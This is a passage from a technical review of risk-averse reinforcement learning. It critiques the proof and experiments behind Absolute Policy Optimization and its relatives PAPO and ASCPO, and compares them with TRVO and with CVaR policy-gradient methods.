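For the mean of the variances, Zhao and colleagues start from an equation that M. J. Sobel published in 1982. Let $x(s)$ be the variance of the return from state $s$. Then

$$x(s) = \omega(s) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, x(s')$$

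$P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy, and $\omega(s)$ is the variance that a single step adds. Once a step's outcome is known, its advantage is $A(s,a,s') = r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)$, where $r$ is the reward. The advantage averages zero under its own policy, so $\omega(s)$ is the average of the squared advantage.

A new policy changes the frequencies of actions and also the advantages themselves. The advantage of a given step changes by $H = \gamma\eta(s') - \eta(s)$. Writing $\mathbb{E}'$ for an average over the new policy's actions and $\mathbb{E}$ for one over the current policy's, the one-step variance changes by

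$$\omega'(s) - \omega(s) = \mathbb{E}'[A^2] - \mathbb{E}[A^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}'[AH] + \mathbb{E}'[H^2]$$

The limits on $\eta$ give a limit $\bar H$ on the size of $H$, which is also zero when the policy doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues replace $H$ with $\bar H$ and arrive at this upper limit for the mean of the variances, $MV$:

$$MV(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}'[A^2] - \mathbb{E}[A^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}'[A]\,\bar H + \bar H^2\Big| + \frac{2\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma^2)^2}\,\omega_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}}$$

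The factor $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ sums the effect over a whole episode, and is about 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states, the worst of which adds a one-step variance of $\omega_{\max}$. If the policy doesn't change, every added term is zero and the formula gives the current variance, so the surrogate equals the true bound at the current policy.

### The step that fails

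The derivation replaces $\mathbb{E}'[AH]$ with $\mathbb{E}'[A]\,\bar H$ and treats the second as larger. This is valid if $A$ is never negative, but advantages are negative about as often as they are positive. When $A$ and $H$ are both negative, $AH$ is positive and $A\bar H$ is negative, so $AH$ is the larger one.

Ignoring discounting, suppose a coin flip sends an agent to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0. The advantage of the flip is 5 or −5. An update then raises the value of the better room to 12. This raises the value of the start by 1, so $H$ is 1 for the better room and −1 for the worse one. The variance rises from 25 to 36, an increase of 11, which the exact formula gives as $2 \times 5 + 1$. But $\mathbb{E}'[A]$ is zero for a coin flip, so the published expression inside the bars allows an increase of only 1. The missing 10 arises because the update improved only the good outcome,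 which is a common way for an update to widen the spread.

The theorem may still hold, because the other terms are so loose that they may cover the error. A slightly larger example shows that they don't always cover it. Let $\gamma = 0.5$ and $k = 0.105$. Every episode begins with a reward of 5, and a coin flip then leads to one of two rooms. One room always gives −20. In the other, the agent chooses between an action worth 5 and an action worth −5, currently with equal probability. Each percentage point added to the better action raises the mean by 0.025 and the variance by 0.25, so $J - kV$ falls by about 0.001. For small changes, the surrogate includes a variance increase of only 0.22 per point, so the surrogate rises. Its exact maximum puts the better action at about 50.04 percent, where $J - kV$ is about 0.00005 lower than before, a tiny loss that contradicts the theorem.

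Using absolute values repairs the step, since

$$\mathbb{E}'[AH] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}'\big[|A|\big]\,\bar H$$

holds for any combination of signs. In the coin-flip example it gives $2 \times 5 \times 1 + 1 = 11$, which is exactly right. The surrogate also stays equal to the true bound at the current policy, because $\bar H$ is zero there. The bars in the published formula contain a second, harmless slip. An upper limit on a change doesn't limit its absolute size, but the argument only needs the upper side. With $|A|$ in place of $A$, the theorem holds.

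The repair makes the surrogate more pessimistic. Near the current policy, $\mathbb{E}'[A]$ and $\bar H$ both shrink with the size of the change, so their product is negligible for small changes. The average of $|A|$ doesn't shrink, so even the smallest change now incurs a penalty proportional to its size. In the two-room example, that penalty outweighs the gain in the mean, and the best update is to leave the policy unchanged.

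### What an exact update would do

Even before the repair, the exact method would often leave the policy unchanged, which the theorem allows. TRPO's penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is roughly the square of the change in the policy, so a small enough step in a good direction always raises the bound. APO's formula contains the square root of the KL divergence, which is proportional to the change itself. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 7$, the values used in the experiments, the last term of the variance limit lowers the bound by about $34{,}650\,\omega_{\max}$ per unit of change in action probabilities, while the mean can gain at most $200\,\epsilon$ per unit. With a single start state and $\omega_{\max} = 1$, no update raises the bound unless some action has an advantage of more than 173 in absolute value.

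The exact surrogate also does not reward reducing the first part of the variance. The formula adds only zero or positive terms to $MV(\pi)$, so the estimate for a new policy is never lower than the current value, however much steadier the new policy is. An exact update can avoid increasing this part of the variance but does not favour policies that reduce it, so any reduction in practice comes from the approximations.

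### The algorithm that runs

In each round, APO collects 30,000 time steps with the current policy, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. It estimates advantages from these data and computes the gradient $g$ of a simplified surrogate with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. It then solves

$$\max_{\theta'}\; g^\top(\theta' - \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12(\theta' - \theta)^\top F\,(\theta' - \theta) \le \delta$$

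where $F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence and $\delta = 0.02$ is the size of the trust region. The solution is a step in the direction $F^{-1}g$, scaled to reach the edge of the region.

This problem approximates the surrogate linearly and the KL divergence quadratically, so APO checks the resulting step. It accepts the step if the measured average KL divergence is within the limit and the simplified surrogate is no lower than before. Otherwise it shrinks the step to 80 percent of its size and tries again, up to 100 times. This line search is what remains of the monotonic guarantee, and it guards against a decrease in an estimate of the simplified surrogate rather than in $J - kV$.

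The simplified surrogate departs from the proof in several ways:

| In the proof | In APO | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalties on the mean and on $MV$ | A limit of 0.02 on the average KL divergence | Assurance that the surrogate lies below $J - kV$ |
| $\bar H$, which is zero at the current policy | A tuned constant | Equality at the current policy, and the lower bound too if the constant is too small |
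| A factor of 1 on the variance terms | A tuned constant | The link between $k$ and the confidence level |
| The worst state | The average state | Protection in rarely visited states |
| Exact advantages | Estimates from a neural network and a finite batch | Certainty about every term |

The dropped penalties are large. At an average KL divergence of 0.02, the square-root term would add at least $495\,\omega_{\max}$ to the variance limit, and $k = 7$ would multiply that by seven. Zhao and colleagues drop them, as TRPO does, to avoid tiny steps. But the penalties might have compensated for the error in the $AH$ step, and the algorithm still uses that faulty term.

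Using averages in place of maxima has some support for the mean return. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves an improvement bound for it that penalises the average divergence between policies instead of the largest. APO's proof does not include a comparable result for its variance terms. The substitution matters most where failures are rare, because a state that appears in one episode out of a thousand hardly affects an average.

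### The effect of fixing $H$

Zhao and colleagues justify a constant for $\bar H$ by noting that bounded rewards keep $H$ bounded. That is true, but the limit is very high. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, values range from −100 to 100. A constant that is safe in every case would be 398, and tuning for performance is unlikely to produce a value that high.

The constant also changes what the update favours. Call it $h$, and let $m$ be the tuned factor on the variance terms. Near the current policy, the expression inside the bars is close to $h^2$, which is positive, so the bars have no effect. If both averages run over the same states, the mean term and the first variance term together amount to

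$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2kmh}{1-\gamma^2}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}'[A] \;-\; \frac{km}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}'[A^2] \;+\; \text{a constant}$$

The first term is the ordinary preference for better actions, with a reduced weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 7$, that weight is about $100 - 704\,mh$, so if $mh$ is above 0.14 it becomes negative and the term favours actions that are worse than average. With the repaired formula, $h$ would multiply $|A|$ instead, and this reversal could not occur. The second term penalises actions whose outcomes differ widely from the expected value of the state. It therefore rewards lower variance, which the exact surrogate does not, but it penalises outcomes that are better than expected as much as those that are worse.

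The settings table in the APO paper lists $k = 7$ but gives neither $m$ nor $h$. Since $m$ multiplies nearly all of the variance penalty, the effective probability factor is closer to $km$ than to $k$. Readers can therefore infer little from the reported value about how cautious the trained policies were meant to be, and can't draw a conclusion about confidence from it.

### PAPO

Proximal Absolute Policy Optimization (PAPO) uses the same simplified surrogate as APO, but replaces APO's one large step per batch with up to 80 smaller gradient steps. APO computes its step direction from the current policy, while PAPO recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it can adjust its direction as the surrogate's slope changes. It stops early if the average KL divergence from the policy that collected the data exceeds the threshold. Zhao and colleagues describe this as their way of implementing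 PPO's clipping, though their settings also list PPO's usual clip ratio of 0.2.

PAPO avoids the second-derivative matrix and the line search. Without the line search, it does not check at the end of an update that the surrogate has risen, and the policy can finish slightly outside the trust region because the algorithm stops only after crossing the limit. All the departures in the table still apply, so any argument for PAPO over APO has to be based on experiments.

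### An earlier guarantee, from reward volatility

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, had already combined a variance-like penalty with a guarantee of monotonic improvement. They penalise the variation of single rewards instead of whole returns. Let $j = (1-\gamma)J$ be the average reward per step, with later steps counting for less. Their reward volatility is

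$$\nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - j)^2\big]$$

and their algorithm, Trust Region Volatility Optimization (TRVO), maximises $j - \lambda\nu^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the aversion to risk.

This objective is much easier to handle because it is an average over single steps. One complication remains, which is that $j$ changes with the policy. Bisi and colleagues show that the change can only help. Suppose we measure the new policy's volatility around the old average $j$ instead of its own average $j'$. The result is too high by exactly $(j' - j)^2$, since squared distances are smallest around the true mean. Therefore

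$$j' - \lambda\nu'^2 = \mathbb{E}'\big[r - \lambda(r - j)^2\big] + \lambda(j' - j)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}'$ now averages over the new policy's states as well as its actions. The last term is never negative, so the proof can drop it. What remains is the mean of an adjusted reward, $r - \lambda(r-j)^2$, with $j$ fixed for the duration of the update. TRPO's argument then applies as it stands. The proof needs no separate limit on the change in variance, which is where APO's went wrong. In practice, TRVO follows TRPO's implementation, so it too replaces the KL penalty with a trust region and loses the formal guarantee.

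Reward volatility also limits the variance of returns:

$$V \le \frac{\nu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The limit is exact when the reward stays constant within each episode and differs only between episodes. Otherwise it can be very loose. If rewards are independent from step to step with a variance of 1, the variance of the return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 50, while the limit is 10,000. Volatility can also be high when the return is certain, as with a policy that always earns 10 and then loses 10. Bisi and colleagues want to penalise this volatility because a trading desk has to answer for its daily results. But if a robot earns its reward only on reaching a goal, the same penalty discourages reaching it, as in the maze of the previous section.

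In a simulated portfolio task, their plain policy-gradient version achieved almost the same trade-off between mean and return variance as Tamar and colleagues' method, and a better one between mean and reward volatility. They also trained TRVO to trade the S&P 500 on daily prices from the 1980s to 2019, in 50-day episodes with transaction costs. For a given level of volatility, TRVO earned more than TRPO with each reward exponentially transformed, and this version of TRPO became unstable at high risk aversion. These tests show that the objective is practical to optimise, but they cover only finance, where rewards arrive at every step.

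### Was APO first?

Zhao and colleagues describe APO as, to their knowledge, the first method that guarantees monotonic improvement of a lower probability bound. Their paper doesn't cite TRVO, which comes close to contradicting the claim. Set $\lambda = k/(1-\gamma)$ and divide TRVO's objective by $1-\gamma$. The result is

$$J - \frac{k\,\nu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2} \;\le\; J - kV$$

A return that is at least the right-hand side is also at least the left-hand side, so TRVO's number is a lower probability bound with at least the same confidence. Its idealised update never lowers that number. TRVO therefore had a lower probability bound with a monotonic guarantee five years before APO, although Bisi and colleagues didn't describe their result this way, and their bound is usually much further below the returns than $J - kV$.

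*Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved monotonic improvement for another mean-variance objective based on individual rewards. Each round adjusts the reward using the current policy's results and then improves the policy with any risk-neutral method. The adjusted reward doesn't depend on the policy being trained, which avoids the complication Bisi and colleagues had to handle.

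APO's novelty is limited to trying to bound the change in return variance directly. Bisi and colleagues thought that TRPO's guarantees couldn't extend to other risk measures because the equations relating those measures across successive states are nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues instead found a way to bound each term in Sobel's equation. With the $|A|$ correction, their approach provides a very conservative guarantee for $J - kV$ itself.

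### Extending the bound to safety at every step

The same group applied the idea to safety limits that must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) maximises the mean return while limiting the highest cost at any step of an episode. To turn this maximum into a sum, its algorithm, ASCPO, records the highest cost so far and counts only increases above it. If costs of 2, 1 and 5 occur in turn, the increases are 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the maximum of 5. ASCPO requires the mean of this maximum plus $k$ times its variance to stay below a threshold $w$.

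The ASCPO proof repeats the step with $A$ in place of $|A|$. It also adds a term of twice the largest one-step variance for each possible number of remaining steps, which doesn't vanish when the policy stays the same. This term doesn't invalidate the argument, because a constraint doesn't need equality at the current policy, but it can make the constraint impossible to satisfy even for a policy that is already safe. The proof has a more serious problem where it removes discounting. For an episode of $N$ steps, it allows for an error of $\epsilon N(1-N)D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ in the estimated change in value. This is negative for any episode longer than one step, so a larger policy change would lower the supposed upper limit. Adding up the errors directly gives $\epsilon N(N-1)D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$, which has the opposite sign.

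The implementation takes the same shortcuts as APO, using tuned constants and averages over states. When no step in the trust region satisfies the constraint, ASCPO makes a recovery update that only reduces cost. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 19 simulated robot tasks with the threshold set to zero, and report lower costs than with methods that constrain only the mean. If costs are never negative, however, the variance term doesn't change which policies are acceptable at that threshold, whatever the value of $k$, because a mean of zero already requires every episode to be free of cost. The variance term can still guide training towards such a policy, but these tests can't show whether $k$ controls the probability of exceeding a limit above zero.

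## What the Absolute Policy Optimization experiments found

The proof behind APO doesn't cover the algorithm as implemented, so the case for using it depends on experiments. Zhao and colleagues ran it on 62 Atari video games and on 12 tasks from GUARD, a collection of simulated robot tasks that members of the same group had built. In the Atari games, the agent reads the console's memory instead of the picture on the screen. In GUARD, a robot has to reach a goal, push a box to a goal or chase moving targets. The robots include a drone, a fixed arm with three joints, a four-legged "ant" and a walker with ten joints.

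Every algorithm used the same small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each epoch consisted of 30,000 time steps of data collection followed by an update. Training lasted 200 epochs (6 million steps) on the robot tasks and 500 epochs (15 million steps) on Atari. APO's probability factor $k$ was 7 throughout.

Zhao and colleagues mainly compared APO with TRPO, PPO and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), an older policy-gradient method without a trust region. On continuous-control tasks, they added three newer methods, AlphaPPO, ESPO and V-MPO. All six methods maximise the mean return. They tested PAPO, the variant of APO that takes many small steps per batch, separately on nine GUARD tasks, two humanoid tasks and three tasks with a robot hand.

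### Which algorithm came first

For each task, Zhao and colleagues recorded which algorithm had the highest mean return and which had the highest worst return, meaning the lowest return of any episode in an epoch. They averaged both returns over all epochs, and again over the last 100 epochs on Atari and the last 20 on GUARD to compare final performance. The average over all epochs favours algorithms that learn quickly, because they have high returns for more of the training. The table gives the number of tasks on which each algorithm came first.

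| Measure | Epochs | APO | PPO | TRPO | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, mean return | All | 26 | 22 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Atari, mean return | Last 100 | 29 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Atari, worst return | All | 26 | 24 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Atari, worst return | Last 100 | 27 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GUARD, mean return | All | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GUARD, mean return | Last 20 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
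| GUARD, worst return | All | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GUARD, worst return | Last 20 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

APO has the most first places in every row, but its lead over PPO on Atari is weak evidence that it is better. If the two algorithms were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 17 would occur about 10 percent of the time. The split for the worst return over all epochs, 26 to 24, is close to the even split expected from equally good algorithms. The abstract's claim of "substantial improvements in worst-case performance" (Zhao and colleagues) is therefore hard to defend for Atari when APO is compared with PPO.

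The lead over TRPO is much clearer. Two equally good algorithms would produce a split as uneven as 29 to 12 only about 1 percent of the time. TRPO is also the more informative comparison, because APO uses the same kind of update as TRPO and differs mainly in its surrogate. PPO differs from APO in both the surrogate and the update, so either could explain a win or loss against it. The equivalent comparison for PPO would have been with PAPO, but Zhao and colleagues did not run PAPO on Atari.

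On GUARD, APO came first on 8 or 9 of the 12 tasks, depending on the measure. If four algorithms were equally good, each would average three first places, and the chance of a particular one winning nine or more would be less than 1 in 2,000. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the tasks as independent, although they combine only seven robots and three kinds of goal.

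### Learning speed

When the Atari results are averaged over the last 100 epochs instead of all epochs, PPO ranks first in five fewer games on mean return and four fewer on worst return. APO ranks first in three more games on mean return and one more on worst return. PPO is therefore relatively stronger early in training and APO relatively stronger late, which gives a rough idea of how much more slowly APO learns.

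On GUARD, PPO learned faster than APO on some of the simplest tasks, but this advantage shrank quickly on harder ones such as pushing a box. APO still ranked first most often on averages that favour fast learning, so there is little sign that raising the bound slows learning much. However, counting first places doesn't measure how many extra steps APO needed on the tasks where it was slower.

### Did the lower tail improve by more than the mean?

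On Atari, APO's lead over PPO is smaller on worst return than on mean return, the opposite of what we would expect if APO helped the worst episodes in particular. Over the last 100 epochs, APO is ahead of PPO by 12 games on mean return and by 7 on worst return. It is ahead of TRPO by 17 games on both. On GUARD, there is almost no difference between the two measures.

An algorithm that simply learns better policies would produce about the same counts, because adding 10 to every return also adds 10 to the lowest one. But the worst return is a noisier measure, and noise pulls the counts towards an even split, so these results could hide a real effect on the tail.

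The counts also don't show how large each win was. APO could be slightly ahead on the 29 games where it came first and far behind on the other 33. Zhao and colleagues address this with a chart that expresses each algorithm's gain over random play as a percentage of TRPO's gain. The percentage becomes unstable when TRPO barely beats random play. If random play scores 100, TRPO 102 and another algorithm 120, that algorithm gets 1,000 percent for leading TRPO by 18 points. The chart stacks all 62 games into one bar per algorithm, so a few games like this can dominate it. The chart also covers only mean returns.

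### What the worst return measures

Zhao and colleagues chose the worst return because they regard $k = 7$ as large enough for the bound to cover nearly every episode. Since an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, an epoch of 30,000 steps contains about 30 episodes or more. The lowest of 30 returns lies, on average, near the 3 percent quantile of the return distribution. This is a reasonable part of the lower tail to measure, but a single epoch gives a very noisy estimate of it. If a failure occurs in 1 percent of episodes, about 74 percent of 30-episode epochs will not include it.

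Averaging over the last 100 Atari epochs covers roughly 3,000 episodes or more, which removes much of this noise. The last 20 GUARD epochs cover about 600 episodes. Neither average removes the differences between training runs, which Jabs and colleagues showed can be large. Zhao and colleagues report the number of random seeds only for their timing test, which used five.

The number of episodes also depends on how the agent plays. An agent that loses after 200 steps fits 150 episodes into an epoch, and the lowest of 150 returns lies near the 0.7 percent quantile. Algorithms with shorter episodes therefore face a stricter test. On Atari, shorter episodes usually mean worse play, so the stricter test probably exaggerates real differences more often than it creates false ones.

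Returns in GUARD also vary for a reason that has little to do with caution. In the tasks with fixed goals, a new goal appears at a random place whenever the robot reaches the old one. A run of distant goals lowers the return of any policy, so the worst episode of an epoch may just reflect bad luck. These tasks tested general skill, and nothing in their design makes the policy with the highest mean return especially risky.

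The published results consist of mean and worst returns during training, so they don't show whether APO raised $J - kV$, the quantity it is meant to raise. A direct test would freeze each trained policy, run it for several thousand episodes, and report the variance, $J - kV$ and a few low quantiles.

### PAPO on complex robots

The most favourable results for this family of methods come from robots with many joints. When the ant and the walker had to push a box or chase targets, APO learned faster than the baselines and reached higher returns. PPO and related methods performed erratically on these tasks and ended with lower returns than TRPO.

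PAPO beat APO and every baseline in the learning curves that Zhao and colleagues present for five GUARD tasks. They report the same for the humanoid and robot-hand tasks, with the clearest gains in making a humanoid stand up and in moving a hand's fingertips to target positions. On these tasks, methods that take many small steps did better than TRPO and APO, so some of PAPO's lead over APO comes from its update procedure.

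The comparison between PAPO and PPO is better controlled, because their listed settings differ only in $k$. The shared settings alone therefore can't explain PPO's poor results on the harder tasks. For this comparison, Zhao and colleagues provide learning curves but not the counts they give for APO.

### Ablations and running time

Zhao and colleagues varied $k$ on one Atari game, Riverraid. Performance fell when $k$ was very small or very large. They attribute the drop at small values to losing control of the lower bound, and the drop at large values to focusing too much on the most extreme outcomes.

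As $k$ approaches zero, APO's objective becomes TRPO's, so the result for small $k$ mostly repeats the comparison with TRPO on a single game. It is still the paper's most direct evidence that the penalty is useful, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. But if the researchers tuned the other constants with $k = 7$, every other value of $k$ was at a disadvantage.

A second ablation compared the tuned constant for $\bar H$, the limit on how much an update changes the advantage of a step, with a value calculated from the current policy. On Riverraid and the task where the ant pushes a box, the two versions improved at a similar rate early in training, but the constant led more consistently to a higher final return.

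APO's extra calculations added less than 5 percent to TRPO's running time in the timing test, in which the ant had to reach a goal, and APO used essentially the same hardware resources. PAPO's running time and hardware use were about the same as PPO's. These figures do not include the time and computation needed to find good constants.

### How strong the penalty was

According to the instructions published with their code, Zhao and colleagues tuned two constants, $\bar H$ and one we will call $\omega$. They searched a grid of 25 combinations, with five values between 0.001 and 0.01 for each constant. The constant $\omega$ replaces the whole factor in front of the main variance terms, which is $m/(1-\gamma^2)$ in the notation of the previous section. In the proof, this factor is about 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the tuned value is at least 5,000 times smaller.

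The effective probability factor, $km$, is then at most about 0.0014 instead of 7. With a factor that small, $J - kV$ is a bound with 98 percent confidence only if the standard deviation of returns is about 5,000. GUARD returns can't vary that much, because a step earns little more than 1 at best and discounting limits the total to about 100 times the largest reward. The argument that a large $k$ makes the bound cover nearly every episode therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues tested.

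In an update, the surrogate multiplies an action's advantage by $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ and subtracts a penalty of $k\omega$ times the squared advantage, where $k\omega$ is at most 0.07. For an advantage of 1, the penalty is less than 0.1 percent of the first term. For an advantage of 100, which is plausible in a game that awards hundreds of points at a time, it is up to 7 percent.

Programs often leave out the factor of 100 or rescale the advantages before an update. If APO's code leaves out the factor, the penalty is a hundred times larger relative to the gain, or up to 7 percent of the gain for an advantage of 1. If the code follows the published formula, the penalty should matter least on GUARD, where rewards are small. But APO had its best results on GUARD, so either the code scales these terms differently or something other than the variance penalty produced much of the improvement.

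The $\bar H$ ablation may also mean that APO works better without the term that contains the error described in the previous section. In the published formula, $\bar H$ multiplies the average advantage in that term. With both constants at 0.01, the term changes the weight on the average advantage by only 0.0014 out of 100, so tuning $\bar H$ to such a low value nearly switches the term off.

### Why a variance penalty might raise the mean

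APO came first on mean return more often than any other algorithm, even though subtracting a penalty from the mean should normally reduce mean return. This may be because failures, such as a walking robot's falls, lower the mean as well as raising the variance, so the penalty helps the algorithm find a policy with fewer failures sooner.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that unexpectedly bad episodes destabilise training. The estimated advantage of an action is noisiest when its outcomes vary widely, so one lucky batch can push the policy towards an action that is no better than the others. Penalising actions with widely varying outcomes could make updates steadier and raise the final mean return, even if the finished policy has as much variance as before.

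Tuning is probably the hardest explanation to dismiss. Suppose all 25 settings in the grid were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed training noise. The best score would then be about two standard deviations above the average. Picking the best setting separately for each task could therefore produce many first places by luck, whereas picking a single setting for all tasks would raise scores far less. The published instructions don't specify which method the researchers used. They also tuned the baselines, and say they selected the best parameters for each task, but TRPO has no equivalent of APO's two extra constants.

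An earlier version of the paper gave the mean extra weight in the objective. Zhao and colleagues first required each update not to lower the estimated mean, found that this often left no acceptable step, and replaced the requirement with a weighted sum of the mean and the bound. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the sum is

$$w_1 J + w_2(J - kV) = (w_1 + w_2)\Big(J - \frac{w_2}{w_1 + w_2}\,kV\Big)$$

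Equal weights therefore have the same effect as halving $k$. The final version's pseudocode drops the weights, but the tuned constants reduce the penalty far more than halving $k$ would.

A few extra experiments could separate these explanations:

- Give TRPO its own 25 settings, varying the size of the trust region for example, and then compare the chosen versions of both algorithms on new random seeds. If APO's lead disappears, tuning was responsible.
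- Shuffle the squared advantages among the actions in each batch before applying the penalty. This keeps the penalty's average size but breaks its link to risky actions. If APO does equally well, avoiding variable outcomes was not the cause.
- Record how much the return changes from one update to the next, and separately measure the return variance of the finished policy. Steadier updates should reduce the first, while fewer failures should reduce the second.

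The experiments also lack a risk-averse baseline. TRVO, the earlier method that penalises the variation of single rewards, would have been a natural choice because its update is much simpler. Without such a comparison, even a clear improvement in the worst returns wouldn't show that APO's complicated surrogate is necessary.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated these results or included APO in a later comparison. The follow-up on safety at every step also uses GUARD, but it tests limits on cost and so doesn't repeat the experiments on return. Zhao and colleagues chose TRPO over their own APO as the follow-up's unconstrained baseline, citing TRPO's "state-of-the-art status" and its existing safety-constrained versions.

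## Policy gradients computed from the worst episodes

Penalising variance improves the lower tail only indirectly, because it also discourages episodes with unusually high returns. A more direct method is to collect a batch of episodes, keep the worst ones and make the actions in them less likely, which targets CVaR, the mean return of the worst $\alpha$ share of episodes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived the formula for the correct update in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, and most later methods start from it.

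### Deriving the gradient

Let $f(z)$ be the probability density of the return and $q$ its $\alpha$-quantile, the VaR. Both depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$. For continuous returns,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{q} z f(z)\,dz$$

A change in the policy alters the probability of each return in the tail and also moves the boundary $q$, so the derivative has two terms:

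$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\int_{-\infty}^{q} z\,\nabla_\theta f(z)\,dz + q f(q)\,\nabla_\theta q\Big]$$

The second term is awkward, because the agent doesn't know how fast the boundary moves. But the tail always contains a probability of exactly $\alpha$, so the derivative of that probability is zero:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{q}\nabla_\theta f(z)\,dz + f(q)\,\nabla_\theta q = 0$$

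Substituting for $f(q)\,\nabla_\theta q$ removes the boundary's movement and puts $z - q$ where $z$ stood in the first integral. The remaining steps are the same as for the gradient of the mean return. With $N$ sampled episodes, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R_i \le \hat q]\,(R_i - \hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

To find the empirical quantile $\hat q$, the algorithm sorts the returns from worst to best and takes the one in position $\alpha N$, rounded up. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[R_i \le \hat q]$ is 1 for episodes with returns at or below $\hat q$ and 0 for the rest. The inner sum is the direction that would make the episode's actions more likely. Its weight, $R_i - \hat q$, is never positive, so the update makes those actions less likely, in proportion to how far the return falls below $\hat q$. Dividing by $\alpha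 N$ averages over the kept episodes. The update doesn't directly reinforce any episode's actions, and other actions become more likely only because the probabilities must sum to 1.

The CVaR gradient estimate is correct on average only if we subtract the quantile from the returns, whereas an ordinary policy gradient allows us to subtract any constant. Suppose returns are normally distributed with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Raising $\theta$ by 1 raises every return by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the estimate averages $1 - 0.8\,\theta$, which is about −7 at $\theta = 10$. The returns in the worst half are then mostly positive, around 9, so the formula reinforces the actions that produced them. Tamar and colleagues give this example in their appendix with the sign of $\theta$ reversed, but correctly conclude that the subtraction is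 essential.

The estimate is biased because $\hat q$ comes from the same small batch, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. The proof that training converges to a local optimum therefore needs batches that grow over time, although $(\log i)^4$ episodes at update $i$ are enough. It also assumes that returns are continuous.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris at $\alpha = 0.05$, with 1,000 games per update. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so waiting for a large clearance scored more but was riskier. The CVaR method reached a lower mean score and a higher CVaR than ordinary policy gradient. Its policy avoided deep wells, the narrow gaps that allow large clearances but raise the height of the stack. Both methods started from a policy partly trained to maximise the mean score.

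### A batch of twenty episodes

With 20 episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the method keeps the worst two. Suppose they return −50 and −20, and the other 18 return 3 or more. The quantile is the second-lowest return, −20. Each weight is the episode's return minus the quantile, so the weights are −30 and 0. After division by $\alpha N = 2$, the update is −15 times the gradient for the episode that returned −50. The episode that returned −20 affects the update only by setting the quantile. Adding 1,000 to the returns of the other 18 would not change the update.

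If the two worst episodes both return −50, the quantile is −50, both weights are zero and the policy does not change. Policy A from the first section returns −50 in a tenth of its episodes and 10 in the rest, so it produces a usable gradient only when a batch contains exactly one failure. This happens in about 27 percent of batches.

### Discarded data

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimator leaves out 95 percent of the episodes the agent collects. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) describes this as a loss of sample efficiency by a factor of $1/\alpha$. To average over 400 episodes, the method must collect 8,000 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 40,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$, while an ordinary policy gradient needs only 400.

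Tamar and colleagues also prove that drawing every episode from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient by at least the same factor. An agent can't do this exactly, since it learns an episode's return only at the end, but a simulator can be altered to make bad episodes more common. In a second Tetris test, at $\alpha = 0.01$ with 200 games per update, they changed the simulator's transition probabilities and reweighted the games to correct for the change, and training converged more than twice as fast.

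### Vanishing gradients

Larger batches solve the data problem but don't help when the worst episodes all have the same return. Suppose a policy returns −50 in 30 percent of episodes and 10 in the rest. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is −50. If failures drop to 20 percent, the worst tenth still consists entirely of failures, so CVaR remains at −50. It starts to rise only once failures fall below 10 percent.

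With 20 episodes per batch, this policy gets a non-zero gradient less than 1 percent of the time, when a lucky batch contains exactly one failure. Larger batches make such luck rarer. Greenberg and colleagues call a flat section of this kind a tail barrier. If a share $\beta > \alpha$ of episodes have the same lowest return, the chance of even one usable gradient in $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

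With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and 400 episodes per batch, this is below one in ten million for a million updates.

Tamar and colleagues considered discrete returns a minor issue because adding a tiny amount of smooth noise to each return would satisfy their theorem's assumptions. But the gradient would then be about as small as the noise. With noise of 0.01, the returns of failed episodes differ by only about 0.01, and so do their weights. Tetris scores vary widely, which may be why the researchers saw no problem there.

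A policy that does nothing can also produce a flat tail. In Mead and colleagues' betting game, described in the first section, training with the CVaR gradient at $\alpha = 0.2$ produced a player who bets almost nothing. Never betting returns exactly 0 in every game, although careful betting would give a higher CVaR.
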